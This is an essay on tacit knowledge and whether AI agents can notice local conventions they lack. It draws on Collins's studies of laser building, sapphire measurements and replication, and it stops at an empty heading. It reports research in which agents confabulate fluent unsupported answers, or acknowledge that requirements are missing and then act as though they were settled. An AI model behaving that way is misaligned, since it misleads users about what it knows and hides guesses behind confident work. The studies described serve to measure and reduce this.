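# Can AI agents recognize when local conventions carry tacit knowledge they lack?

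## What it means to notice missing knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through contact and that their written records do not contain. Sociologists of science have studied it since the 1970s, often by following scientists who tried to repeat an experiment from a published account and could not. AI agents now face the same difficulty, since they often start work with a group's documents but no contact with the group.

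A small example is a diagram in *Systems with Small Dissipation* (1985), by the Moscow physicists Braginsky, Mitrofanov and Panov, which shows a cylindrical crystal hanging from a very short thread. Their laboratory measured how long sapphire crystals ring, and Western laboratories had trouble matching the results. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) observed in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic, with the thread shortened for convenience. The short thread was part of the technique, because it was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. Nothing on the page indicated that the length mattered. A Glasgow group, which had been using longer threads, learned this by watching a Moscow physicist at work.

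### Tacit knowledge and local conventions

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 2009; first published 1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), works through examples. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a mistaken theory of how she does it. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, though any description they could give would fit millions of others.

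Polanyi explained such cases by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts. If she turned her whole attention to those acts, she could no longer ride. When people know something only by relying on it, they can describe it badly or not at all. Teaching does not remove this difficulty, because the pupil has to close the gap between instruction and performance himself, and in doing so he discovers something the teacher could not tell him.

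Collins defines tacit knowledge more practically, as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or have not, set out in formulas, diagrams or verbal instructions. This includes things people could write down but haven't, such as many habits of working groups. Anyone can write down the length of a thread, and the Moscow group could have explained its choice in a sentence. Collins sorts tacit knowledge into kinds, partly by why it stays unsaid.

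Collins's sense of tacit knowledge is the one that matters here, but philosophers also use the term in another. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, in terms of the internal structure that causes and explains a system's behaviour. A model could have tacit knowledge of English grammar in Davies's sense and still lack what a particular laboratory passes on at the bench.

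A local convention is a way of doing, naming or recording things that a group shares but its written records don't explain. Software teams have many such conventions. According to *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), when the intent behind a design is missing from the record, people depend more on the project's oral history, and AI tools cannot use information they cannot access.

Not knowing a convention differs from not having looked up a fact. *ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that find the right note or record but don't read it, then write code for a format they have assumed. Acting before obtaining the necessary information accounted for 8 of 30 failures on one set of test tasks and 11 of 30 on another. Opening the file would fix such cases, but it would not have helped the reader of the Moscow diagram, who had already opened it.

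Vocabulary illustrates the boundary between public and local knowledge. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) examines the reverse situation, in which the agent is the insider and a person cannot follow its reply. It distinguishes terms established in a field, such as "CUPED adjustment", from labels the agent coined during the work, such as "crn_hierbm25_L". A stranger can look up the statistical term in the literature, but only whoever coined the label, or their records, can explain it. Many conventions of human groups can also be explained only by insiders or their records, but the insiders have used them for years and no longer think of them as specific to the group.

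### Models, agents and what they do with a gap

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Further training gets it to continue a question with an answer. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, stress that models learn from written text, while small groups of experts settle much of what they know in conversation.

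An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as file search, code or laboratory instruments. It receives the result of each step before taking the next. Unlike a model answering a single question, it can therefore respond to a gap in its knowledge by opening another file, trying a procedure to see whether it fails, or asking a person.

A model can also fill the gap by confabulating, which means giving a fluent, specific answer that it has no basis for, with no sign that the answer is a guess. Neurologists use the same term for patients who fill holes in memory with invented detail. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, remarked that ChatGPT gave out fabrications as fluently as facts, so a reader cannot tell them apart by the prose. The more common word is hallucination, but *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects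 it because it suggests a system that perceives or believes something that is not there. The paper also argues that a model has no commitments about the world that could be false. The term confabulation leaves that larger claim open, because it describes only the answer and its lack of a basis.

Instead of guessing, an agent can abstain by declining to give a definite answer or by saying what is missing. Abstention comes in degrees. In *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, the person coding a transcript finds the first missing fact that could change the result and judges how the agent responded to it. The agent may ask and wait, ask while going ahead, go ahead without asking but mark its assumptions, go ahead and treat its assumptions as established, or leave out the affected part of the work without explanation. Asking and waiting is full abstention,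 while acting on an unmarked assumption is confabulation. Silent omission is harder to classify because the agent has not guessed, but the user does not learn that anything was missing.

### Noticing, locating and asking

"Recognizing" that knowledge is missing can mean noticing that something is missing, locating the gap in a particular word, step or setting, or knowing what to ask and whom to ask.

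Suppose a man bakes his late grandmother's cake from her handwritten card, and it comes out dry. He remembers how the cake tasted, so he notices that the card leaves something out, but he blames the oven, buys a thermometer and bakes another dry cake. He has actually been adding too much flour, because "cup" in his grandmother's kitchen meant a small teacup. He has read the word a dozen times without questioning it. If he asks his aunt whether the recipe is right, she will say yes, because she has always used the teacup. He needs to ask someone who baked in that kitchen what "cup" means. A guest who had never tasted the original might have followed the same card and served the dry cake without noticing a problem.

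*Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) separates noticing a gap from locating it. A model receives a question and must say whether anything is missing and, if so, list the missing items. These are typically undefined variables or omitted numbers, which a solver can find by tracing what the answer depends on, because the calculation can't be completed without them. The cake recipe, however, can be followed without the teacup, so a good score on incomplete arithmetic is weak evidence that a model can notice when it lacks knowledge of a convention.

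Research on students separates noticing missing knowledge from asking about it. In *Student Questioning*, a review of this research, van der Meij (1994) treated being perplexed and framing a question as different stages, and thought moving from the first to the second was probably very difficult. Many studies record only whether a student asked, so they can't distinguish students who noticed nothing from those who noticed but didn't ask. In one of van der Meij's experiments, students with low self-esteem reported more uncertainty than others but did not ask more questions.

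In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, Miyake and Norman (1978) had sixty undergraduates learn a computer text editor from an easy or a hard manual. Half had already received some training on a similar editor. With the easy manual, novices asked about more concepts than trained students did (2.1 against 0.8 on average, adjusted for each student's general tendency to ask). With the hard manual, novices asked about fewer (1.1 against 1.8). Miyake and Norman concluded that novices faced with expert material lack the framework they need to form a question.

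This has not held up as a rule about how many questions people ask. Van der Meij reported that nine out of ten studies found people with less prior knowledge asking more. But an outsider can ask many questions and still miss the one that matters. Collins describes an experimenter who "does not know the right questions to ask", while the colleague who could answer does not realize there is anything to tell. He compares the insiders to the people an anthropologist studies, who cannot describe their assumptions because they take them for granted.

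Agents, too, can notice that information is missing and still take actions that depend on it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested agents with task information withheld in simulated environments, including an online shop. There, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 ordinary actions, not counting turns spent asking questions. In 920 of them, its output explicitly acknowledged that requirements were missing or unclear, but a second model judged that all 920 actions depended on the missing details. An evaluation that checked only for the acknowledgement would have counted nearly all 960 actions as successes.

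Even strong models can do much worse when they fail to find things out. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) compares the first plan a model submits when it has to get hidden facts from a person with the plan it submits when it has all the facts from the start. For every model, missing facts hurt performance more than errors in modelling and solving the problem did, and those errors almost vanished on easy and medium tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model in the comparison, returned an unworkable first plan on 58% of tasks when it had to ask. The comparison shows that models did not obtain the facts, but not whether they overlooked the gap or noticed it and asked about it badly.

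### Why a convention is harder to spot than an unknown fact

Readers often notice when they lack a fact, as when a strange abbreviation stops them. A convention expressed in familiar words gives them no such cue, because an ordinary reading is always available and usually makes sense. Polanyi called words in use transparent because the reader looks through them to what they mean. Similarly, in the research on the psychology of questioning that van der Meij reviews, people are most likely to be perplexed by something that resembles what they know well but is distinct enough to be interesting, and they are indifferent to what is too familiar.

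*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) measured the effect in language models. The paper defines a local meaning as the meaning or scope that a document or community gives to a term. In one example, a distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. The ordinary meaning of the word suggests that the distributor must also report a confusingly similar name that is not in the exhibit, but the contract's definition implies otherwise. The reporting clause alone gives no hint that the word has a special meaning, because it was written for readers who know the definitions.

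In a controlled comparison, Wu and Xiao made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked models multiple-choice questions without giving them the definitions. GPT-6-astra answered 36.5% of questions wrongly when the term was a common word with a new meaning, 12.7% when it was an invented word, and 4.2% when it was a word in its usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash made more errors, in the same order: 44.2%, 25.3% and 14.8%. The models likely fell back on a familiar meaning where one existed. Rarity cannot explain the pattern, because the invented words were the rarest but did not produce the most errors.

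The models had little trouble using a definition once they had one. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 70% to 97% correct when it was given the source's wording. When it had to explain the term itself without the source, and then answer with that explanation in view, it reached only 71%, correcting 86 answers but spoiling 79. Its explanations were plausible but had no basis in the source, and its stated confidence did little to indicate when it was wrong.

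Language models drafted most of these questions and their answer keys, and some keys for the real documents were unsound. The keys for the invented vocabularies are better supported, since two checking models both upheld the key on 18 of the 20 questions sampled. The test was easier than working with real tacit knowledge in that a definition existed and the experimenters could put it back, but harder in that the models could not search, abstain or ask questions.

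The effect may extend beyond single words. Collins and Thorne describe what they call overshadowing, in which one answer dominates written discussion so heavily that a model repeats it even after a small change to the question has made it nonsensical. A model could make much the same mistake when a group follows a standard procedure with one local departure.

No one can fairly expect a reader to notice every local exception. Wu and Xiao point out that when a passage contains no hint of one, the reader may have no way to infer the right meaning from that passage alone. The reason to look further then has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a result that looks wrong or a second document that does not fit the first. Checking every ordinary word is impractical because each search takes time and most would turn up nothing.

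## How laboratory know-how fails to reach the written page

When scientists try to repeat an experiment from its published account, a failure can alert them that the account left something out. Someone who only reads the account gets no such clue. Sociologists have traced several of these failures in detail. In one, a laser produced no beam, and in another, a measurement was eight times lower than the published one.

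### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. These lasers need an even electrical discharge, but at higher pressures the current tends to break down into an arc. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half that. It sent current across the laser's axis in pulses too short for an arc to build up. It became known as the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

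Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed members of each. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors, every laboratory had learned through visits, telephone calls or people who moved from one laboratory to another. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved someone moving for a long period.

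Every laboratory that passed on the skill of building the laser had a working one of its own. Respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

Some of what the written sources left out was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done the work but never lets anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which withheld a good deal because visitors did not know what was important to ask. The early articles mainly claimed priority, and some respondents thought they would have misled a builder more than they helped. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned its authors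 to check the tolerances. Collins accepted that someone could succeed without contact by reinventing the device. One British and one French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

Some know-how went unwritten because the successful builders did not understand it themselves, so secrecy can't explain its absence. The best-known example concerns inductance, the tendency of a circuit to oppose changes in its current. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the laser's big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead from it to the top electrode. The lead was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser did not work. People who had visited a working laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows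 which parts to connect, and readers rightly ignore how long its lines are. The Moscow drawing of a crystal on a short thread did show the length that mattered, but readers could ignore it for the same reason.

The 1974 paper gives a different example, in which a scientist at the Canadian laboratory realized from experience that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. The story about the leads therefore relies on Collins's memory some fifty years later. In both versions, a laboratory could have a working laser without knowing why it worked, so even an honest and thorough written account could have left out the reason.

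Instructions can also mislead by appearing to demand too much. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory gave others the equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely. One laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The laboratory that struggled had the correct equations but did not know how far it could depart from them. It could not find out by testing a laser, because it was still trying to make the parts.

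A British group outside Collins's sample built what seemed to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but the copy failed, and the group could not explain why and gave up. The failure was easy to see, since a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, but the scientists had no visible difference between the lasers to investigate. The cause was much harder to identify, especially since one respondent told Collins that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. An agent whose program crashes is in a similar position, because the crash shows that there is a problem but not necessarily which assumption to question.

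### The quality factor of sapphire

The physicists who tried to match the Moscow sapphire measurements got a result, so they needed something to compare it with. They were measuring the quality factor, or Q, which describes how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, its vibration shrinks to about 37% of its starting size in *Q*/(π*f*) seconds. The sapphire samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 4×10⁸ corresponds to about 53 minutes, and a Q of 5×10⁷ to less than seven.

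For about twenty years, researchers at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 4×10⁸ for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow wanted to repeat the measurement because a material with a high Q would make better mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. Collins reports that none of them had measured a Q above about 5×10⁷ before the summer of 1999.

The gap might have arisen because the Moscow measurements were wrong, the Russian crystals were unusually good, or the Western groups lacked some part of the technique. The Moscow group did little to clear this up, and let people think it might have special crystals developed for military use. But there was some reason to suspect the Western groups' technique, since the Moscow values contradicted no accepted theory and mistakes tend to make the measured Q too low. A vibrating crystal can lose energy in many ways,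 for example through its thread or to the remaining air, but there are few ways for it to gain energy by accident.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high value, but within a few days of arriving in Russia, the Glasgow physicists had become convinced that the Moscow results were genuine. Their leader, whom Collins calls Donald, attributed this to working beside Checkhov, who correctly predicted which changes to the apparatus would improve the result and which would make it worse. The trust was therefore partly personal, but it also rested on predictions that the Glasgow group saw come true on its own equipment.

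Checkhov left behind a piece of Russian sapphire that he had said had a high Q. The Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, trying twenty ways of suspending it, and got no higher than about 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal's Q was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that people would take such a sequence of events almost as disproof of a paranormal effect, but the Glasgow group kept its confidence in Checkhov.

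He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. In mid-June, after a further week's work, the group measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West, and got a similar result from American-grown sapphire. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. By then it was hard to defend the explanation that only Russian crystals were good enough.

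#### What the visits supplied

The visits changed many details of the Glasgow group's work besides the length of the thread. To measure Q, the physicists hung the crystal in a loop of thread or wire, clamped the ends above it, pumped out most of the air, set the crystal vibrating and watched the vibration die away. The clamp had to grip the thread sharply where it entered, without cutting it. People had described this requirement in words, but the group had to watch Checkhov to learn how many tiny adjustments to the clamp might be needed after a poor result.

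The group had been using steel piano wire, and Checkhov gave them fine Chinese silk thread. The Moscow physicists had found by trial and error that other silks gave lower values. Fine tungsten wire could do better, perhaps by a factor of two, but it needed polishing to just the right degree, which nobody could specify, and it made the clamping more critical. The experimenters therefore used silk for most runs and saved tungsten for a final measurement.

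Grease shows how little a true written instruction can convey. The Moscow physicists wrote in their 1985 book that a fatty film between thread and crystal was important, and gave pork fat as an example. The Glasgow group had been using a commercial grease called Apiezon, but switched to lard after watching Checkhov. He rubbed lard into a thick thread, wiped most of it off and hung the crystal from that thread, which left a thin ring of grease. He then hung the crystal from the fine silk so that the silk sat in the ring. The thread wobbled if there was too much grease, and stuck and slipped if there was too little. When one run gave a slightly lower Q than expected, the experimenter thought there had probably not been quite enough grease, judging only by how the ring had looked.

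Checkhov's other method of greasing the thread was to draw it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group tried the ear and found that some people's skin greased the thread reliably but other people's was too dry. The group began recording in its notebooks who had greased each thread.

The Glasgow physicists also had to learn when to distrust a steady result. They would experiment for a morning, get the same Q several times and be tempted to accept it as the crystal's true value. Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed such a figure. He had time to do this because he pumped out the chamber for only about half as long as they did, accepting a poorer vacuum until the final runs. Agreement between repeated runs had made the Glasgow measurements look sound, but the runs may have agreed only because they shared the same losses.

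Because the visits changed so many things at once, the study can't show how much each change contributed. Personal contact also wasn't the only possible route. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had independently matched the Moscow results using tungsten wire, and an American group had apparently measured high values in glass by an entirely different method.

#### Trust and persistence

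Collins argues that scientists often have to trust a result before they can repeat it, because people will not keep trying after many failures unless they already trust the result. The usual view is that trust comes after replication. A physicist told him that the helium-neon laser needs such patient adjustment that anyone who did not know it could work would never believe it could. Collins also wanted scientists to publish how hard a procedure is, because knowing this helps people persist.

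If the Moscow measurements had been wrong, the Glasgow group's trust in them could have kept it working on them for even longer. The mislabelled crystal shows how this could happen on a small scale. The group spent three weeks trying to improve its technique to reach a number that Checkhov had given it by mistake. A known target helps an outsider notice a shortfall, but the outsider also has to consider that the target may be wrong.

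### Disagreements over cells and worms

In biology, two laboratories can each produce a plausible result and have no reason to doubt it until they compare. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible Research* (2014) describes a collaboration between Mina Bissell's laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and a group in Boston. Both groups were breaking down breast tissue and using fluorescence to sort the cells by type. They used the same tissues and protocols but got different results. After a year of checking every aspect of the process, they found that the results differed because the two laboratories stirred the tissue at different speeds while breaking it down.

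A stirring speed is easy to write down, and either group could presumably have reported its own if asked, but nobody had thought it could affect the result. The groups' only warning was that their results disagreed. A laboratory working alone from the same protocol would have obtained and sorted cells, with no failed apparatus or target number to make it check the stirring.

Unexplained disagreements can also have causes other than unwritten technique. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* describes a disagreement between laboratories at Brown University and Johns Hopkins University that used the same line of breast cancer cells. The cells came from a single lot from one supplier, and the laboratories shared written procedures and gave staff formal training. A standard identity test matched all nine genetic markers to the supplier's reference. Yet the two sets of cells differed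 in appearance, gene activity and how strongly the hormone estradiol made them multiply.

Johns Hopkins sent its cells to Brown, where one person examined both sets, to separate the effect of the cells from the effect of the people handling them. The differences remained. Genetic variation within the frozen batch had caused them, so watching more of each other's bench work would have helped little. In the sapphire case, the Glasgow group's success with an American crystal suggested that the difference was in technique. Someone who sees only that two results disagree cannot tell whether the materials or the technique is responsible without exchanging either the materials or the people.

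Research on ageing in roundworms offers a more encouraging view of written methods. Gordon Lithgow of the Buck Institute in California, who studies compounds that might extend life, told Cosmos magazine that results he could not reproduce had traumatised him (*Roundworms test our progress on anti ageing*). Laboratories had often disagreed about which compounds worked. Scientists had proposed many reasons, and *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species reveals assay-specific effects* mentions missing detail in published methods and differences in reagents, experimental technique and statistics.

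Lithgow, Monica Driscoll of Rutgers University and their colleagues responded by running the same lifespan experiments in three laboratories, on 22 strains from three species. Driscoll said in a Buck Institute statement that "documenting in unprecedented detail everything we do" had brought the three laboratories close to identical results. *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* reports high agreement between the laboratories but relatively low agreement between individual trials. Much of the remaining variation therefore did not come from differences in the laboratories' habits.

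This is good evidence that people can write down much more of a laboratory's practice than they usually do, but not that the written instructions would have been enough for a stranger. The three laboratories were collaborating closely, so they could ask one another about ambiguous instructions and use disagreements between their results to find where they needed to write more.

### The experimenter's regress

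All these scientists had some standard to judge their work by, even if it was only a partner's result. In the early 1970s Collins also studied physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and they had no such standard. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had built the first detectors and claimed to have found the waves. When Collins set out to compare this field with laser-building, he realized he could not tell which physicists had a working detector, because the physicists themselves were arguing about that.

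He called the problem the experimenter's regress. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, a physicist has to build a good detector and look. To know whether the detector is good, the physicist has to know whether it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether there are waves to detect, which is the original question. If another group copies Weber's detector and sees nothing, Weber may have been mistaken or the group may have missed an unwritten part of his technique, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

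Laser builders escaped the circle because everyone agreed on what a working laser did. The sapphire experimenters only partly escaped it. They had a claimed value to aim for and good physical reasons to think mistakes would lower the measured Q, but they could not be sure the claim was right until 1999.

In Collins's account, scientists escape the regress by argument and eventually by broad agreement about whose work to accept. Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that when results in novel research conflict, the only way to choose between them is to judge the competence of the experimenters. Agreement, in their view, settles which theory to accept, which experiments are reliable and which scientists are skilled, all at the same time.

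The dispute over Weber's detectors fits this less well. According to Collins himself, critics had to persuade others that Weber had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling. People can check a statistical calculation without first deciding whether gravitational waves exist. They still have to agree on how much an error matters, which is where Collins finds the social judgment, but they are not choosing between experimenters on reputation alone.

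The regress is most severe at the frontier of research, but a milder version can arise in routine work for anyone who has only documents. If a group's records describe how to produce a result but not what a good one looks like, an agent can follow the procedure, get a plausible number and be unable to tell from it whether anything was missing. Someone in the group may see at a glance that the number is wrong.

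### Can tacit knowledge excuse any failed replication?

If an experiment can fail because the experimenter lacks an unwritten skill, then scientists whose findings do not replicate can always suggest that the other laboratory lacked it. No failed replication would then count against the original finding, and the idea of tacit knowledge would protect false results as well as true ones.

Psychologists have made this kind of appeal. Mindwise's *A flair for science* quotes the psychologist Jacob Jolij on experiments that stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses. He wrote that getting good effects takes a lot of tacit knowledge about handling subjects and positioning the coil. He thought the same was probably true of experiments that manipulate social situations, so people should not be too quick to accept a negative replication. He may well be right about the skill involved, but we can't tell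 from the argument alone how many negative results it would take to change his mind.

Statistics from past replications do not settle the matter. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* examines a large project to repeat published psychology experiments, whose organizers had rated beforehand how much expertise each replication would need. Among the replications rated as needing moderate or high expertise, effects clustered around zero, though the original studies had reported effects similar to those of the easier experiments. The paper tentatively suggests that the replications differed from the originals in ways that mattered. But the same pattern could appear if complicated experiments were more likely to produce false findings, for instance because they leave researchers more choices.

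A better reply is that claims about missing skill can be tested. Experimenters who have a skill that produces an effect should be able to demonstrate it under conditions both sides accept, and to teach it to others. The Moscow technique met this standard when a Glasgow physicist used it at Stanford on an American crystal. Psychologists can do something similar by involving the original researchers in the replication. Lakens (2022) describes one such collaboration, which tested the action-sentence compatibility effect, in which people are supposed to respond faster when their movement matches one described in a sentence. The original experiments had 44, 70 and 72 participants. The replication had 1,278 and found median effects close to zero, within a range the researchers had declared negligible in advance. Original researchers who have helped plan a test like this will find it harder to blame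 the result on the replicators' lack of skill.

Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, studied how researchers now make such agreements. They interviewed researchers and read documents from 16 publicly funded replication projects in the Netherlands, mostly in psychology, and watched the work in six of them. The Dutch teams did most of their negotiating before they had results, whereas Collins had found scientists negotiating over what a result meant after they had it. The teams wrote their procedure and criteria for success in a public plan, known as a pre-registration, and often showed it to the original authors or other experts. One team had to decide what would count as repeating a finding that 98% of participants behaved as predicted. Its members argued over thresholds of 50% and 75%, and chose 75%, partly because they expected reviewers to find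 50% too lenient.

Advance agreement reduced the opportunity for excuses but did not remove it. Some teams that failed to find the original effect ran extra analyses to see whether it appeared under particular circumstances. In another project, researchers agreed on the data but still argued for a long time about whether they had replicated the finding, because some had come to think their own criteria were too strict. One researcher whose replication failed remained sure the effect was real and said only that "we cannot show it in the lab".

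Pre-registration is also limited by tacit knowledge, because researchers can specify in advance only what they have thought of. Bissell's laboratory and its Boston partner could have agreed on tissues, protocol and criteria for success without either having a reason to mention the stirring. An original author who approves a replication plan may overlook such a detail for the same reason it never appeared in the paper. Appeals to tacit knowledge are most credible when someone later identifies the missing detail, as these laboratories did, or at least teaches another group to get the result. If neither happens, the appeals become less convincing each time a careful replication fails.

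### Finding the gaps by trying the protocol

Brenninkmeijer and her colleagues also recorded when their replicators noticed that the written methods were incomplete. Many had expected the work to be easy. One researcher said at first that replication meant doing everything "completely by the book", and another thought the only task was to transfer the original materials to newer software.

The researchers mostly discovered the gaps by trying to carry out the instructions. One had to decide whether something counted as an "operation" in the original authors' sense. Another read the instructions differently each time. A third praised the original paper for its detailed reporting, yet said that her team could not have repeated its analysis without talking to the authors. In these projects, researchers often found that knowledge was missing when they had to make a decision the text did not settle.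 This can happen without a failed experiment and well before there is a result to compare with a target. But the researcher has to notice the decision, and the physicist who puts a capacitor on the bench makes one without noticing.

Some of the knowledge passed between people, as Collins had described. In one experiment, the experimenter had to be strict and cold enough to put participants under stress. A new assistant learned this by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants so they knew how it felt. Another researcher, training an assistant to use an eye tracker, told her to practise on a roommate and gave her three people's telephone numbers in case it went wrong.

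Doing a replication changed how some researchers read. One of them, whom the ethnographers call Nadia, said that she could no longer read an article without noticing how much information was missing. Her colleagues wondered why she was being so difficult about such articles. She thought it was because they had not yet done a replication.

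## Kinds of tacit knowledge and what a model trained on text can have of each

One laser builder might leave a trick out of a written account to keep it secret, and another might leave out how he did his wiring because he never suspected that it mattered. Only the first could supply the missing detail if someone asked. Collins has sorted cases like these twice. In 2001 he listed the kinds of knowledge that scientists can pick up by visiting another laboratory, and in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps people from putting it into words.

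### What a visit can pass on

Collins's article on sapphire lists five kinds of tacit knowledge. One is *concealed knowledge*, which is what someone prefers not to tell or a journal has no room to print. Checkhov's habit of accepting a poorer vacuum until the final runs is at least partly concealed knowledge, because published reports are unlikely to mention the vacuum in exploratory runs.

*Mismatched salience* arises when two parties attend to different variables in a new and difficult experiment, where countless variables might matter. For example, the Glasgow group had hung its crystals on threads about as long as the suspensions planned for full-scale gravitational-wave detectors, which made sense because the group wanted to build detectors. Checkhov kept his threads as short as possible to waste fewer attempts.

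*Ostensive knowledge* is what people can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel a thing, when words, diagrams and photographs fail. One example is the right amount of lard on a thread. The Glasgow physicists began with what Scots dialect calls a "daud" of it, and had no exact term for the film that had to remain. Collins also includes how much care the clamp needed, since we have no exact words for degrees of care.

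With *unrecognized knowledge*, a scientist does something without realizing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without realizing that it matters either. Some builders learned this way to mount the capacitor close to the laser's electrode. In a 2000 working paper, Collins gave another example, the varnish that Stradivari taught his apprentices to use long before anyone understood its importance.

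*Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge* covers things people do without knowing how, such as speaking their native language in acceptable phrases. They learn these through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. The category has a double name because some people expect science to eventually explain such abilities in terms of the brain, while others consider language a social accomplishment that no study of brains could explain. Collins saw no sign that this knowledge passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of science. The Glasgow leader recalled that he and Checkhov "hardly needed to exchange words", which may reflect this shared background.

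Collins's categories can overlap. He placed the knowledge of how to grease a thread under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge. Knowledge can also move out of the category it started in. As a science develops, its practitioners find out which of their habits matter and can then write them down, or engineers build the skill into equipment that users only have to switch on.

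### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins's 2010 book divides tacit knowledge into weak, medium and strong kinds, according to how hard each is to make explicit. *Relational tacit knowledge*, the weak kind, "just happens not to have been explicated" (quoted in Taber 2013, *Personal or Collective Knowledge*). *Somatic tacit knowledge*, the medium kind, depends on the nature of the human body and brain. *Collective tacit knowledge*, the strong kind, belongs to a social group, and a person acquires it by taking part in the group's life.

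Riding a bicycle involves both somatic and collective knowledge. Polanyi wrote that a cyclist leaning by an angle α at speed *v* keeps their balance by steering into a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/α. Nobody can ride by calculating the curve, but Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might, so the obstacle is a limit of human bodies.

Riding a bicycle in traffic depends on local conventions. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* quotes Collins's description of how a cyclist at a busy junction has to make eye contact with drivers in just the way that secures a safe passage. The right way in Amsterdam may be wrong in Delhi. Collins makes a similar point with Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who learns a dance after seeing the steps once. Collins finds that believable but does not believe that Data could then improvise. Whether a new step counts as improvisation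 or foolishness depends on fashion, place and partner, and Collins thinks a dancer can judge this only after living among people who dance.

Making knowledge explicit can also mean different things. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, distinguishes four senses in the book: saying more, transforming one pattern into another, building a machine that does the task, and explaining the task scientifically. A formula for balancing a bicycle makes that skill explicit in the scientific sense, and a robot that can balance one makes it explicit in the mechanical sense, but neither helps a person learning to ride very much.

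The categories in the two lists don't match one to one. According to Commoncog's summary, people leave relational knowledge unsaid because they want to keep it to themselves, find it too much work to spell out, explain it badly, or don't know that it matters. Relational knowledge therefore includes both concealed and unrecognized knowledge. It also includes mismatched salience, since either party could describe the neglected variable once somebody mentioned it. Ostensive knowledge is harder to place. Enough measurements might eventually replace a demonstration, which would make it relational, but judging a ring of grease by eye also takes trained perception, which is somatic. Some uncognized knowledge is somatic and some is collective.

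The 2001 list therefore divides what laboratories fail to tell each other more finely than the 2010 list does, while the 2010 list adds detail about abilities that played little part in the sapphire case. Nearly everything the Glasgow group learned was of the kind that Collins later called weak. Taber, however, understands the 2010 book to treat laboratory craft as an example of collective knowledge, whereas Collins and Thorne use the laser's short lead to illustrate relational knowledge.

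Commoncog also reports Collins's observation that people acquire the strong kind most easily and have the most trouble with relational knowledge. They absorb the customs around them from birth without noticing. The order of difficulty may differ for a language model, which has no body to practise with but is trained on text describing the customs of more places than any person could visit.

### What each kind leaves on the page

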